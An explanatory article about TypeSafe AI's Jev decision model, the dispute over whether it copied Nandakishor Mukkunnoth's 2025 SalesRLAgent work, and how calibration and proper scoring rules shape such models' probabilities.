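# Jev, SalesRLAgent and the Spread of AI Decision Models: The Copying Claim and the Evidence

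## Jev, decision models and the dispute over who came first

Jev is a decision model, an AI model that answers questions without generating text. A program sends it a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. The San Francisco company TypeSafe AI launched Jev in mid-September 2026, and its founder, Diogo Almeida, presented it as the first of a new class. Within days, Nandakishor Mukkunnoth, an Indian researcher who runs the company Convai Innovations, objected that he had published the same concept in March 2025, in a paper on predicting whether a sales conversation will end in a sale. By October, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cloudflare, Perplexity and many independent developers had released decision models.

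The accusation against TypeSafe has two versions, which need different evidence. On 18 September, Nandakishor M, posting under a shortened name, complained in *I Built Non-Autoregressive Decision Models a Year Ago* that TypeSafe had presented "the exact same non-autoregressive decision concept" as a breakthrough while an open-source researcher was overlooked. That complaint is about priority and credit, and it could be fair even if nobody at TypeSafe had heard of him. By 12 October the accusation was stronger. The Tom's Hardware article *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market* (Ferreira, 2026) ran under a headline in which the researcher claims that TypeSafe copied the research. Publication dates can establish who came first, but proving copying would also require evidence that TypeSafe knew of the earlier work and used it.

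### How a decision model answers

An ordinary language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, is autoregressive, meaning that it produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each depending on those before it. Suppose a programmer gives it a customer's message and asks which of three teams should deal with it. The model processes the whole prompt, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until it has written an answer such as "payments". A program then has to extract the answer from the text. If the programmer also asks how confident the model is, it generates a figure in the same way. In *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) objects that this figure is just more text. A model's probability of producing the words "90% confident" does not establish a 90% probability that its answer is right.

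A decision model stops before the language model writes any text. By then, the language model has turned the prompt into an internal representation, long lists of numbers that encode what the text is about. Hume argues that this is enough for a task such as choosing among three queues. As the neural network's last step, a small function maps the representation to one number per option.

Those raw numbers can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With *n* options and raw numbers *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, the probability of option *i* is

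$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. If the raw numbers for "payments", "account" and "other" are 3.4, 0.7 and 0, their exponentials are about 30, 2 and 1, and dividing each by 33 gives probabilities of 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the raw numbers, so adding 5 to all three would not change them. For a yes-or-no question, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* is the raw number for "yes" minus the raw number for "no".

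Chat models use softmax too, at every step, across a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. A decision model uses it once per question, across the caller's own short list, and skips the loop. (This describes the general design. TypeSafe has not published how Jev works inside, and Hume pieced together an account by sending it some 10,000 requests.)

### One support ticket

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) reproduces in full a real request and its answers, which a site that benchmarks Jev against language models recorded on 21 September 2026. The request contains a customer's support ticket and four questions about it. The customer writes that a third payout this week has bounced with an error message, that two contractors are waiting to be paid by Friday, and that the status page shows no problem. The ticket is the *state*, TypeSafe's word for whatever the questions are about, which can be plain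 text or structured data.

| Question | Type | Possible answers | What Jev returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this ticket? | choice | billing, technical, account, sales | billing, 0.97 |
| Does the customer need a reply today? | noul | yes, no | 0.89 for yes |
| How frustrated is the customer? | score | calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated, angry | frustrated, 0.66; expected level 2.34 |
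| Is the customer asking for a refund? | noul | yes, no | 0.07 for yes |

A *choice* question picks from a list, and the caller describes each option in plain words ("payments, payouts, invoices and refunds" for billing). A *noul*, short for Bernoulli, gives the probability that a statement is true. A *score* places the state on an ordered scale with levels numbered from 0, and the expected level is their probability-weighted average. Here "frustrated" (level 2) has probability 0.66 and the expected level is 2.34, so practically all the remaining 0.34 was on "angry" (level 3), since 0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 3 = 2.34.

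Choice and score answers also come with a separate confidence value, according to the *Introduction* to TypeSafe AI's documentation. This value summarises how concentrated the probabilities are, so it is not an independent check on whether the answer is right.

Ordinary code handles the rest. In the Jevals sketch, the program puts the ticket in the billing queue, sorts tickets by frustration, and replies first to those whose probability of needing a reply today exceeds 0.9. This ticket got 0.89, so the customer with two contractors to pay doesn't get a priority reply. Whoever chose the 0.9 threshold is responsible for that outcome.

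Real uses follow the same split. In *Routing Agents with Jev and Laya*, Dubois (2026) replaced a chat model with a decision model for routing in an application that sends each customer request to one of four specialist AI agents. In a refund example from TypeSafe's Allie Laabs, Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for money back, and the application's code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit.

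The second-ranked answer sometimes matters as much as the first. Jevals also asked about a coding agent trying to run a forced push, a command that can overwrite other people's work. The software could run it, ask a human or block it. Jev gave 0.50 to asking and 0.49 to blocking, but a program that kept only the top answer would discard the evidence that they were nearly tied.

### What Jev cannot do

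At launch, Jev accepted only text, up to about 32,000 tokens. A choice question can list up to 255 options, and a score can have 2 to 10 levels. The probabilities of a choice always add up to 1, so a ticket that belongs to none of the listed teams is still assigned to one of them. Jevals therefore advises callers to include an "other" option.

Jev answers each question independently of the others. TypeSafe counts this as a strength because extra questions barely lengthen the response time and cannot affect one another's answers. However, nothing keeps the answers consistent. Jev could give a high probability to both "the customer wants a refund" and "the customer only wants information", and the calling code would have to resolve the contradiction.

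Jev does not reason step by step either. TypeSafe recommends questions that a knowledgeable person could settle in a few seconds, and tells developers to break up anything larger. In its example, a developer assessing a startup pitch asks separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then combines the scores with a formula. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026), citing TypeSafe's documentation, reports that Jev also cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic. Jev is therefore suited to judging whether an email is a complaint about an invoice, but not whether the invoice is overdue.

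Some of these limits were TypeSafe's decision. *Jev*, an undated TypeSafe AI post about version 1.14.0, announces experimental support for images and longer inputs behind "danger zone" settings. It says that version 1.13.0 could already handle images, and that the company deliberately capped input length because reliability drops on long inputs. The update also added a fourth question type, *box*, which returns a rectangle around something in an image.

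At Jev's launch, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) claimed that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true only in the narrow sense that Jev can't return an option it wasn't given. It can still give a wrong option a score of 0.97.

### What the probabilities are supposed to mean

Whether 0.97 can be trusted depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Suppose a model gives its chosen team a probability of 0.8 on each of 100 tickets. If about 80 of them went to the right team, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 60 did, it is overconfident. TypeSafe's stated goal for Jev is calibration, as AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) reports, and the company calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD).

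The property is useful because it lets a programmer derive a threshold from costs. Suppose a human check costs $1 and missing an urgent ticket costs $20. Checking saves money on average when the chance of urgency is above 1 in 20, so the program should send every ticket scored above 0.05 to a person. That rule works only if tickets scored 0.05 are urgent about 5% of the time. If the model returns 0.03 on tickets that are urgent one time in ten, the program will send them on without a check, and nobody will notice for a while.

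A calibrated model can still be uninformative. If one ticket in ten asks for a refund, a model that returned 0.10 for every ticket would be perfectly calibrated but no help in identifying the refund requests. Almeida's main argument is that a model that gets a task right 95% of the time still can't automate it if its output doesn't show which cases fall in the other 5%. Calibration alone doesn't fix that, since the model could return 0.95 on everything and be calibrated. Its probabilities also have to be high on easy cases and low on hard ones.

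In the comparison table, Almeida explains "calibrated" as higher confidence meaning higher accuracy, which is a weaker condition than confidence matching accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time when it returns 0.90 and 80% of the time when it returns 0.99 would meet the weaker condition despite being badly overconfident.

### Is it just a classifier?

Many people thought so. Hume quotes a post on X: "12 million views for a JSON classifier? Yeah, we're in a bubble." (JSON is a common format for structured data.) Jevals concedes that "JSON classifier" is close to accurate.

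A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, such as a few thousand old tickets, each marked with the team that handled it. It can choose only among those teams, so if the company adds another, someone has to gather new examples and train it again. The classifier is the fastest option, though. Jev needs no examples. The caller describes the options in words and can change them with every request, which is known as zero-shot classification.

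A language model can take new options on every request too, and developers can force its output into a fixed format that a program can read. But it still writes the answer token by token, and any confidence figure it includes is also generated text. Jevals gave the payouts ticket to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google language model, as a plain prompt. Gemini gave the same four answers as Jev: billing, yes, frustrated, no. Jev was faster, though, and attached probabilities that code could use directly.

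The comparison with classifiers also matters for Mukkunnoth's claim, because "the same concept" can be read broadly or narrowly. Any neural network trained as a classifier can produce a probability without generating text. Accepting an arbitrary question with arbitrary options at the time of the request is a much more specific idea. Mukkunnoth partly acknowledges this, describing his earlier model as "vertical", meant for sales conversations, and Jev as a "horizontal" generalisation of the idea.

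### TypeSafe and Diogo Almeida

Almeida founded TypeSafe in 2024 with Erik Gafni, who had built an AI company for DNA sequencing, and Sasha Sheng, a former research engineer at Meta. Almeida previously worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers, and on InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that preceded ChatGPT. That work explains the "ChatGPT pioneer" label in headlines such as *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic* (Daws, 2026).

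His pitch for Jev partly criticises that earlier work. In an interview of 22 September, which appears in Chinese in 华尔街见闻's *Codex和Claude Code都跑偏了，前OpenAI研究员称Jev出现前AI世界是个悲剧*, he argued that training on human approval pushes models towards safe, common answers and distorts their probabilities. He said this makes them pleasant to talk to but poor at decisions. TypeSafe calls its alternative a System One model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking.

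The company worked for two years without public announcements and had $40 million in funding before its big round, which came less than a month after the launch. TypeSafe AI's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) reports that the round, led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. Deutscher's *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation* (2026) gives the same figures. Investors have therefore staked a good deal of money on the idea that Jev is new. At launch TypeSafe released no weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and no model card, the usual document describing a model's design and testing. Mukkunnoth, who had published his own weights and data, emphasized this.

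### Chronology

- **2024:** Almeida, Gafni and Sheng found TypeSafe.
- **March 2025:** Mukkunnoth publishes the paper on his sales model, SalesRLAgent.
- **September or October 2025:** Mukkunnoth publishes a second paper, on schema-based decisions. He gives the month as September, though its number on the preprint server belongs to October.
- **14 September 2026:** TypeSafe announces Jev.
- **18 September:** Mukkunnoth posts his claim, together with an open decision model that he calls RL Agent.
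- **20 September:** Botmonster Tech reports that developers have built over 3,000 code repositories exploring Jev in five days.
- **23 September:** Dubois publishes his trial of Jev and of Laya, the name by which Mukkunnoth's open model is now known.
- **9 October:** TypeSafe announces its $870 million round.
- **13 October:** Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, reports the release of Microsoft-Decision-1. Ferreira had already listed Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies with such models a day earlier.
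- **18 October:** Zinner (2026), in *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, compares Jev with four newer models: Microsoft's, Perplexity Decider, Clef and Clef Flash.
- **30 October:** മാത്യുക്കുട്ടി (2026) profiles Mukkunnoth and Laya for Mathrubhumi, a newspaper in his home state of Kerala, under a Malayalam headline about decisions made within seconds.

The best-supported launch date for Jev is 14 September, the date on TypeSafe's own post, which describes Jev as available "today". Jevals and AI Engineer both give 15 September, and Daws's report came out on the 16th. Time zones might explain the discrepancy, since an evening announcement in San Francisco would already fall on the 15th in Europe and Asia, but this is a guess.

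Laya's release date is less certain. Some accounts give the day of Jev's launch and others 18 September. A launch-day release looks unlikely, because Mukkunnoth says he decided to build the model in response to Jev. His post of 18 September presents the open model under its earlier name. *I Built Non-Autoregressive Decision Models with RL a Year Ago* (Mukkunnoth, 2026), a revised version of the post for Laya's own site, uses the new name but gives only the month. The model was therefore public by 18 September and was called Laya by 23 September, when Dubois wrote about it.

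None of this changes the order of the main events. Mukkunnoth's first paper came out about eighteen months before Jev. TypeSafe already existed by then, but its founding date doesn't show when it settled on its design, and it published nothing about its method during its stealth years that would show this.

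## What the 2025 SalesRLAgent paper contains and how it compares with Jev

Mukkunnoth bases his case on two papers from 2025, which he signed with the shortened name Nandakishor M. In his complaint, posted on 18 September 2026, he says that in March 2025 he published the first paper, the trained model, the conversations he trained it on, a Python package and a Reddit thread explaining the approach.

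In his account of Jev's launch, Mukkunnoth complains that a funded lab "packages the same core idea horizontally" and gets the glory. He does not allege that anyone at TypeSafe had read the paper or used his files. He later cut the passage about the funded lab from the version on Laya's website, but kept the charge that TypeSafe had presented the same concept as new.

The word "copied" comes from Ferreira's October headline, and the article's social media summary says "allegedly copied researcher's architecture". A Chinese news summary of the article, IT之家's *Jev引爆决策AI模型新赛道，爆红后被卷入原创争议* (2026), describes a plagiarism dispute, but the claims it attributes to Mukkunnoth are about priority. He is reported as saying that the paper of 30 March 2025 had already proposed a model for estimating probabilities, that he had released the weights and data, and that the paper got less attention because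 it covered only sales. He may have made stronger claims to Tom's Hardware than in his own post, but if so, IT之家 did not report them.

### How SalesRLAgent works

*SalesRLAgent* (Nandakishor M, 2025) describes an attempt to estimate the probability of a sale after every turn of a sales conversation. Most competing products looked up passages in the seller's documents and had a language model write an answer from them. These products could answer customers' questions, such as what the premium plan costs, but couldn't alert the salesperson when a customer was losing interest.

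A model that does this needs many conversations with known outcomes. Companies rarely publish theirs because they contain private information, so Mukkunnoth used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate more than 1.2 million. He used templates for 15 industries and programs that varied the length, the style and the customer's objections. The conversations run from 3 to 27 turns, with a median of 8, and 56% end without a sale. Each is labeled with its outcome and a conversion probability for every turn.

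Mukkunnoth then turned the words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. He used a ready-made OpenAI embedding model that Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud service, and it returns 3,072 numbers per text. He writes that he had first wanted to build his own model, but this one worked surprisingly well.

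The embeddings are part of what he calls the state, meaning the situation a model faces when it has to act. This sense is common in reinforcement learning but differs from TypeSafe's. The state combines embeddings of the conversation so far, with more weight on recent and important parts, and features he designed by hand. These features include the number of questions, how quickly the customer replies, the sentiment of the turn, the representative's sales technique, and signs of objection or interest.

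An encoder network condenses the state, and a policy network turns the result into a conversion probability between 0 and 1. A value network predicts how much reward the model will go on to collect. Training methods of this kind usually need such a prediction to judge whether an estimate did better or worse than expected. Another module rates how far to trust the probability by checking how closely the conversation resembles the training data and whether several versions of the model agree. Mukkunnoth calls this meta-learning, but the term normally means training a model to learn new tasks quickly, which is also what the work he cites for it is about.

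The program returns the probability and the confidence rating, then repeats the process at the next turn. An eight-turn conversation therefore produces eight probabilities, which might rise from 0.4 to 0.8 as the customer starts asking about contract terms.

### Where the reinforcement learning comes in

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and adjusts according to the rewards they bring. Here the action is the probability estimate, and the reward measures its accuracy. Training began with ordinary supervised learning, then moved on to reinforcement learning, starting with the simpler conversations. The whole process took about six hours on standard processors.

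Reinforcement learning is an odd fit for this task. GPT-4o has already written the transcript, so an estimate of 0.7 has no effect on what the customer says next. Mukkunnoth compares SalesRLAgent to a chess engine, but a chess engine's moves change the position it faces next. During training, SalesRLAgent's task is close to ordinary prediction, with a reward in place of the usual measure of error. The same is true of a model that judges a support ticket, since its output doesn't change the ticket. Training this way isn't a mistake, but readers can learn little from the label "reinforcement learning" about what two such systems have in common.

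The reward formula would be far more informative, but he doesn't give one. Suppose the model earned a point whenever its estimate fell on the right side of 0.5. Then 0.51 and 0.99 would earn the same reward for a conversation that ended in a sale, so readers couldn't treat the estimates as probabilities. Other rewards avoid this problem, but he doesn't specify which kind he used.

In September 2026 he described the method as PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each training step can change the model's behaviour. In the 2025 paper he doesn't name PPO, but writes that he tried several algorithms and settled on "a specialized reinforcement learning algorithm" with properties such as conservative updates and strong regularization. He may well have used PPO, which fits that description, but some related algorithms fit it too. Someone who read only the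 paper could not have identified the algorithm or repeated the training.

### What 96.7% accuracy can show

Nandakishor M reports that SalesRLAgent predicted the outcome correctly 96.7% of the time. GPT-4 scored 59% when he simply asked it and 62% when he included a few examples in the prompt. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored 69%, the better of two unnamed commercial products scored 73%, and a hybrid of a language model and conventional machine learning scored 75%. The 34.7-point lead he advertises is over GPT-4 with examples, and his lead over the hybrid is 21.7 points.

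GPT-4o decided how each of the 1.2 million conversations ended, and the paper describes no separate test set of real ones, so the 96.7% accuracy was most likely measured on synthetic conversations too. If so, SalesRLAgent learned to recognise how GPT-4o writes a conversation that will end in a sale. GPT-4o may well make the customer in such a conversation sound keen from early on, whereas real customers can sound keen and then stop answering emails. High accuracy on such data shows that the networks can learn a pattern from embeddings and features, but not how well they would predict real sales.

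Several details make the 96.7% accuracy figure even harder to interpret. He doesn't say at which turn he measured accuracy, and the outcome is much easier to predict after the last message than after the third. If the test conversations had the same balance as the full dataset, a program that always answered "no sale" would have been right 56% of the time, only slightly less often than GPT-4 at 59%. When he switched off components one at a time, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 95% without "caching optimization". A cache stores results so that the program needn't compute them again, which should make a system faster without changing its answers. Either the component did something beyond caching or the measurement was noisy, and he doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

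The SalesRLAgent paper leaves its model's probabilities largely untested. Besides accuracy, it reports an AUC of 0.98, which means that if one picks at random a conversation that led to a sale and one that didn't, the model gives the first a higher score 98% of the time. AUC measures only ranking, so halving every probability would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC. The paper reports no measure of calibration, which is the property TypeSafe claims for Jev. The turn-by-turn probabilities in the training data can't fill this gap, because they are part of the synthetic material and aren't based on real frequencies.

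The SalesRLAgent paper reports that each prediction takes 85 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 3,450 for GPT-4, which makes it about 40 times faster. It isn't clear whether the 85 milliseconds include the time taken to get the embedding from Microsoft's servers.

The best evidence in the paper, on its face, is a field trial with real customers. Over 90 days, 217 sales representatives held 12,433 conversations, some with SalesRLAgent's guidance and some with only their usual tools, assigned at random. With guidance, the conversion rate was 43.2% higher, the sales cycle 22% shorter and the average deal 14% larger. For example, if 10% of conversations led to a sale without the system, about 14.3% would with it. That would be a remarkable effect for a sales tool, but the paper doesn't report either group's actual conversion rate, the size of the groups or any margin of error,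 which readers would need to judge the result. The trial also tested the whole product, which gave advice on handling objections and could fetch relevant information, so it can't separate the value of the probabilities from the value of the advice.

None of this affects the paper's date. A weak experiment can still contain an idea first.

### The second paper

The second paper's framework uses neither a schema, meaning the caller's list of questions and permitted answers, nor reinforcement learning. Mukkunnoth's September post nevertheless describes the paper as "the exact framework for schema-based decisions guided by reinforcement learning". If that description were right, the paper would support his claim better than SalesRLAgent does.

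Nandakishor M (2025), in *Confidence-Aware Routing for Large Language Model Reliability Enhancement*, deals with language models that make things up. The usual remedy is to check an answer after the model has written it. He proposes to estimate beforehand whether the model is likely to get the answer wrong, and to send doubtful questions elsewhere. His system computes three signals and adds them up with weights:

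$$C = w_1 C_{\text{sem}} + w_2 C_{\text{conv}} + w_3 C_{\text{learned}}$$

The first term, *C*<sub>sem</sub>, compares the language model's internal representation of the question with an embedding from another model that he treats as reliable. *C*<sub>conv</sub> measures whether the representation stabilizes in the later layers of the network, by dividing the variance in the first half of the layers by the variance in the second half. *C*<sub>learned</sub> is the confidence that a small network predicts directly from the final representation.

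The system uses fixed score thresholds to decide how to handle each question. At 0.75 or above, the language model answers alone. Between 0.55 and 0.75 it looks up documents first, between 0.35 and 0.55 a larger model takes over, and below 0.35 the question goes to a person. "What's the best restaurant" scored 0.579, so the system would look up documents before answering. "What is my personal email address" scored below 0.2 and went to a person.

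Mukkunnoth trained the confidence estimator on 72 examples, which he had sorted into high, medium and low confidence. The training minimised the error against those labels, which is supervised learning. He did not use reinforcement learning at any stage. A caller cannot supply a question or a list of options, and the four destinations are written into the program.

Like Jev, the system in the paper computes confidence inside a neural network before anything generates text, and leaves the action to ordinary code. TypeSafe AI's documentation lists "confidence-gated routing" among its patterns for developers, which is a fair name for what the paper proposes. But sending uncertain cases to someone better qualified is common practice in machine learning, and the paper presents its work as part of an existing literature on measuring uncertainty.

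Mukkunnoth originally wrote that the paper laid out the exact framework, but has since softened the wording slightly to "formalizing the framework." The revised post keeps the references to schemas and reinforcement learning.

### SalesRLAgent and Jev side by side

| Feature | SalesRLAgent (March 2025) | Jev (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text to reach its answer | No | No |
| Output | One probability per turn | A probability for every option |
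| Question | Will this conversation end in a sale? | Whatever the caller asks in the request |
| Several questions at once | No | Yes, in parallel |
| Input | A sales conversation | Any text or structured data |
| Separate confidence value | Yes, from similarity to training data and agreement between models | Yes, for choice and score questions, from how concentrated the probabilities are |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes; reward formula unpublished | Yes; method unpublished |
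| Underlying model | OpenAI embeddings plus his own networks | Unpublished |
| Released | Paper, weights, dataset, package | Hosted service, documentation, prices |

SalesRLAgent and Jev both read probabilities off a neural network's internal representation, and a program can use the result without parsing a sentence. Mukkunnoth was already arguing in 2025 that sales staff needed a number within milliseconds, while chat models gave them paragraphs after several seconds. Almeida makes the same argument about software.

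But many text classifiers have these features, including some much older than either system. Jev differs from those classifiers in being able to take a new question with each request, an ability SalesRLAgent lacks. Given the ticket about the bounced payouts, SalesRLAgent would return the probability of a sale. Answering even a closely related question, such as whether the customer will ask for a discount, would require new labels and retraining.

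Outside observers tend to identify the same features of Jev as new. *Our Own Jev* (2026), written by developers who built similar models, credits Jev with popularising the typed interface. Maier (2026), in *Laya, Jev and the Return of the Discriminative Model*, writes that "the interface is the substance of the idea". A survey of the field, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), emphasises the parallel sampler, which processes the state once and reuses the result for every question. SalesRLAgent has only one question, so it would gain nothing from this reuse.

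When Mukkunnoth built Laya, a general decision model, in September 2026, he adopted TypeSafe's three question types, including the invented word "noul", and its name for the training method. He wrote that he wanted to "fix every architectural limitation of the old approach". It is reasonable to reuse a good interface, but he would hardly have needed to borrow this one if SalesRLAgent had already contained it.

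SalesRLAgent, the older system, arguably had the more ambitious confidence measure. Jev's confidence value summarises probabilities the caller already has, while SalesRLAgent's is supposed to flag conversations that look unlike anything in the training data. It could in principle return a probability of 0.9 with a warning not to rely on it. Mukkunnoth says he added this module after early versions made confident mistakes on unusual conversations. He reports that accuracy fell to 94% without it, but not how often the warning was right.

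The underlying models can't be compared. According to the evidence audit *Typed Decision Models* (2026), Jev's architecture, training data and reward are not public, and TypeSafe describes the model only as "neither small nor an LLM". *The Hitchhiker's Guide* attributes an encoder design to TypeSafe, which is hard to reconcile with that description. Either way, nobody outside the company can confirm the claim in the Tom's Hardware summary that Jev has SalesRLAgent's architecture. That architecture would also be a strange thing to copy, since it consists of a commercial embedding model, a list of sales features and some networks whose size and layout the paper doesn't give.

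### Four separate claims

"TypeSafe copied his research" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

The mildest claim is that Mukkunnoth was first. His work predates Jev, but whether it contains the same idea depends on how broadly the idea is stated. Before TypeSafe, he published a model, trained with reinforcement learning, that reads a conversation and returns a probability without writing any text. However, neither of his papers contains a model that answers whatever question the caller poses. Publishing before Jev also does not establish that he was first overall.

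His view of what was new has also changed. In the 2025 paper he made a narrow claim, that he was the first to combine reinforcement learning, Azure OpenAI embeddings and meta-learning to predict sales in real time. He named a study of how online shoppers move through a website as the work closest to his own. He made the broader claim, that he had invented a kind of model, after Jev's launch.

Then there is the claim that TypeSafe should have cited him. Here the evidence would have to show that the two works are close enough for a well-informed researcher to connect them, and that TypeSafe published something in which people expect citations. So far it hasn't. Almeida's launch post is a product announcement, and TypeSafe has released no technical paper. One can fairly criticise that, as Mukkunnoth does, but it's a complaint about secrecy towards everybody. If TypeSafe does publish a paper,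 it will need a section on earlier work, and SalesRLAgent would be a reasonable entry in it, along with a long list of other classifiers. (There is a citation in the other direction. His second paper refers to the InstructGPT paper, of which Almeida is a co-author.)

To show that TypeSafe took the idea from him, someone would need evidence that a person there knew of his work before the company settled on its design, such as an internal message linking to the paper or testimony from a former employee. An odd detail that both systems share and that two teams would be unlikely to come up with separately would also count. No such evidence has surfaced. The paper, the model and the Reddit thread were all public, so TypeSafe's staff could have seen them, as could anyone else. The features the systems share are generic, and two teams could easily arrive at them independently. Even if TypeSafe did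 take the idea, a company may lawfully use an idea from a published paper unless a patent covers it, because copyright protects only the text and the code. The accusation would therefore be of bad manners, or perhaps dishonesty about what is new, but probably not theft.

The most serious version of the claim is that TypeSafe took Mukkunnoth's code, data or weights. Evidence of this would include identical passages of code, leftover file names, or outputs from Jev that only his model or data could explain. There is no such evidence either, and taking the weights would make little technical sense. His networks take 3,072 numbers from a particular embedding model plus a set of sales features, and they produce one probability, so they would be useless for sorting support tickets. Use of his dataset is harder to rule out, because TypeSafe hasn't disclosed what it trained on, and a company that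 gathers text from many places could have included open sales conversations without thinking about it. But that is true of every public dataset, and Mukkunnoth doesn't allege that TypeSafe used his.

### Does TypeSafe's time in stealth settle anything?

In its defence, TypeSafe can point out that the "two years in stealth" Almeida mentions would have begun around September 2024, about six months before the SalesRLAgent paper, so Mukkunnoth's work can't have been the reason for founding the company.

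The paper could still have influenced the product, since young companies change direction. Almeida also writes that the question of why so little automation existed had driven him for four years, but that only shows what problem he cared about. A design note or code history from before 30 March 2025 that contained Jev's basic design would rule out the paper as the source.

Mukkunnoth's start date is also vague. If the 90-day trial took place as he describes, SalesRLAgent was in use by the end of December 2024. So both were probably working for several months without having published anything, in which case neither could have learned from the other's publications. This makes independent development quite plausible but doesn't prove it.

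### Reactions, and no reply from TypeSafe

The announcement of Laya received more than 1,200 points and about 300 comments within a day on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. According to Maier, who writes a newsletter on AI, most of the commenters were arguing about who had the idea first. Maier calls this dispute the least interesting part of the story. In Maier's view, Laya is a very fast classifier, which is what many companies need, and Jev is a real product but "not the revolution the launch copy described".

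Ewerlöf (2026), in *The rise and fall of Jev hype*, is more sympathetic to Mukkunnoth on novelty. Ewerlöf calls Jev a general-purpose classifier and writes that the idea of non-autoregressive decision models with reinforcement learning goes back more than a year, but the link given as support leads to Mukkunnoth's own website, so it is not independent evidence. A newspaper profile in Kerala by മാത്യുക്കുട്ടി credits Mukkunnoth with opening the way to big changes in AI.

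Researchers who write about decision models mostly treat Jev as the reference point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls it "category-defining", a judgement about influence that Mukkunnoth could accept without giving up his claim. Part of that influence may come from how Jev was released. IT之家 notes that TypeSafe launched it as a complete service, with an interface for programmers, documentation, development kits and a price list.

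A thorough search found no public reply from TypeSafe to any of this. The launch post came out four days before Mukkunnoth's complaint, so it can't be a reply, and IT之家's summary of the Tom's Hardware article contains no comment from the company. The silence is weak evidence either way. TypeSafe would have good reason to keep quiet if it had copied him, but if it had never heard of him, it might also see no need to answer a blog post that doesn't accuse it of having read his work.

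## How models are trained to give honest probabilities, and the work older than both

Neither Mukkunnoth nor TypeSafe has published the reward used in training. The reward determines which probabilities a model learns to return. Some rewards lead a model to return 0.7 for things that happen 70% of the time, while others that look just as reasonable lead it to return 1.0 for the same things.

Suppose 70% of the tickets about bounced payouts need a reply today, and nothing in the text shows which ones. The best answer for each of these tickets is 0.7. Now suppose the reward in training is the probability that the model placed on the correct answer. If the model returns *q* for "yes", its reward is *q* when the answer is yes and 1 − *q* when the answer is no. Its average reward is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which rises with *q*. Returning 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.58 and returning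 1.0 gives 0.70, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty that every such ticket needs a reply today, even though 30% of them don't.

Taking the logarithm of that probability fixes the problem. The average reward becomes 0.7 ln *q* + 0.3 ln(1 − *q*), which is −0.611 at *q* = 0.7 and −0.935 at *q* = 0.95. At *q* = 1 it is minus infinity, because three tickets in ten are not urgent and the model gave that outcome no chance. The average reward is highest where its slope, 0.7/*q* − 0.3/(1 − *q*), is zero, which is at *q* = 0.7. The same calculation gives *q* = *p* for any true probability *p*.

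### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a paper on decision models that reason before they answer, gives the standard definition. A rule is *proper* if the true probabilities earn the best average score, and *strictly proper* if no other probabilities do as well. People often call the true probabilities "honest", a term from human forecasting, where a forecaster may state a probability he doesn't believe. A model has no separate private opinion, so "honest" only means that its probabilities match the true frequencies as far as the input reveals them.

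Write *q*ᵢ for the probability on option *i*, *y* for the correct option, and *y*ᵢ for a number that is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. With the signs arranged so that higher is better, the three usual rules are

$$\text{logarithmic: } \ln q_y \qquad \text{Brier: } -\sum_i (q_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{spherical: } \frac{q_y}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}}$$

For yes-or-no questions, people usually count only the gap on "yes" in the Brier score, which halves the score. The table uses this halved score to show the average reward for each answer about the payout tickets, where the true probability is 0.7.

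| Probability returned | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical | Probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.250 | 0.707 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **−0.611** | **−0.210** | **0.762** | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | −0.935 | −0.273 | 0.715 | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | −∞ | −0.300 | 0.700 | **0.70** |

Proper scoring rules all favor the same best answer, but they penalize other answers differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives the example of a model that returns 0.99 for something that turns out to be false. The Brier penalty is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic penalty, which has no maximum, is 4.6. A company that worries mostly about rare, confident mistakes would therefore prefer the logarithmic rule.

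None of these three rules takes account of the order of the options, which matters for a score question. Jev put 0.66 on "frustrated" and 0.34 on "angry" for the customer with the bounced payouts. Suppose the customer was in fact angry. The logarithmic rule gives −1.08, and it would give the same −1.08 if Jev had put the 0.66 on "calm", which is a much worse mistake. The ranked probability score handles this by comparing running totals:

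$$\text{RPS} = -\sum_{m} (Q_m - Y_m)^2$$

Here *Q*ₘ is the total probability on levels up to *m*, and *Y*ₘ is 1 if the correct level is *m* or lower and 0 otherwise. The penalty is 0.44 if the 0.66 is on "frustrated" and 1.31 if it is on "calm", which is two levels further from the correct one.

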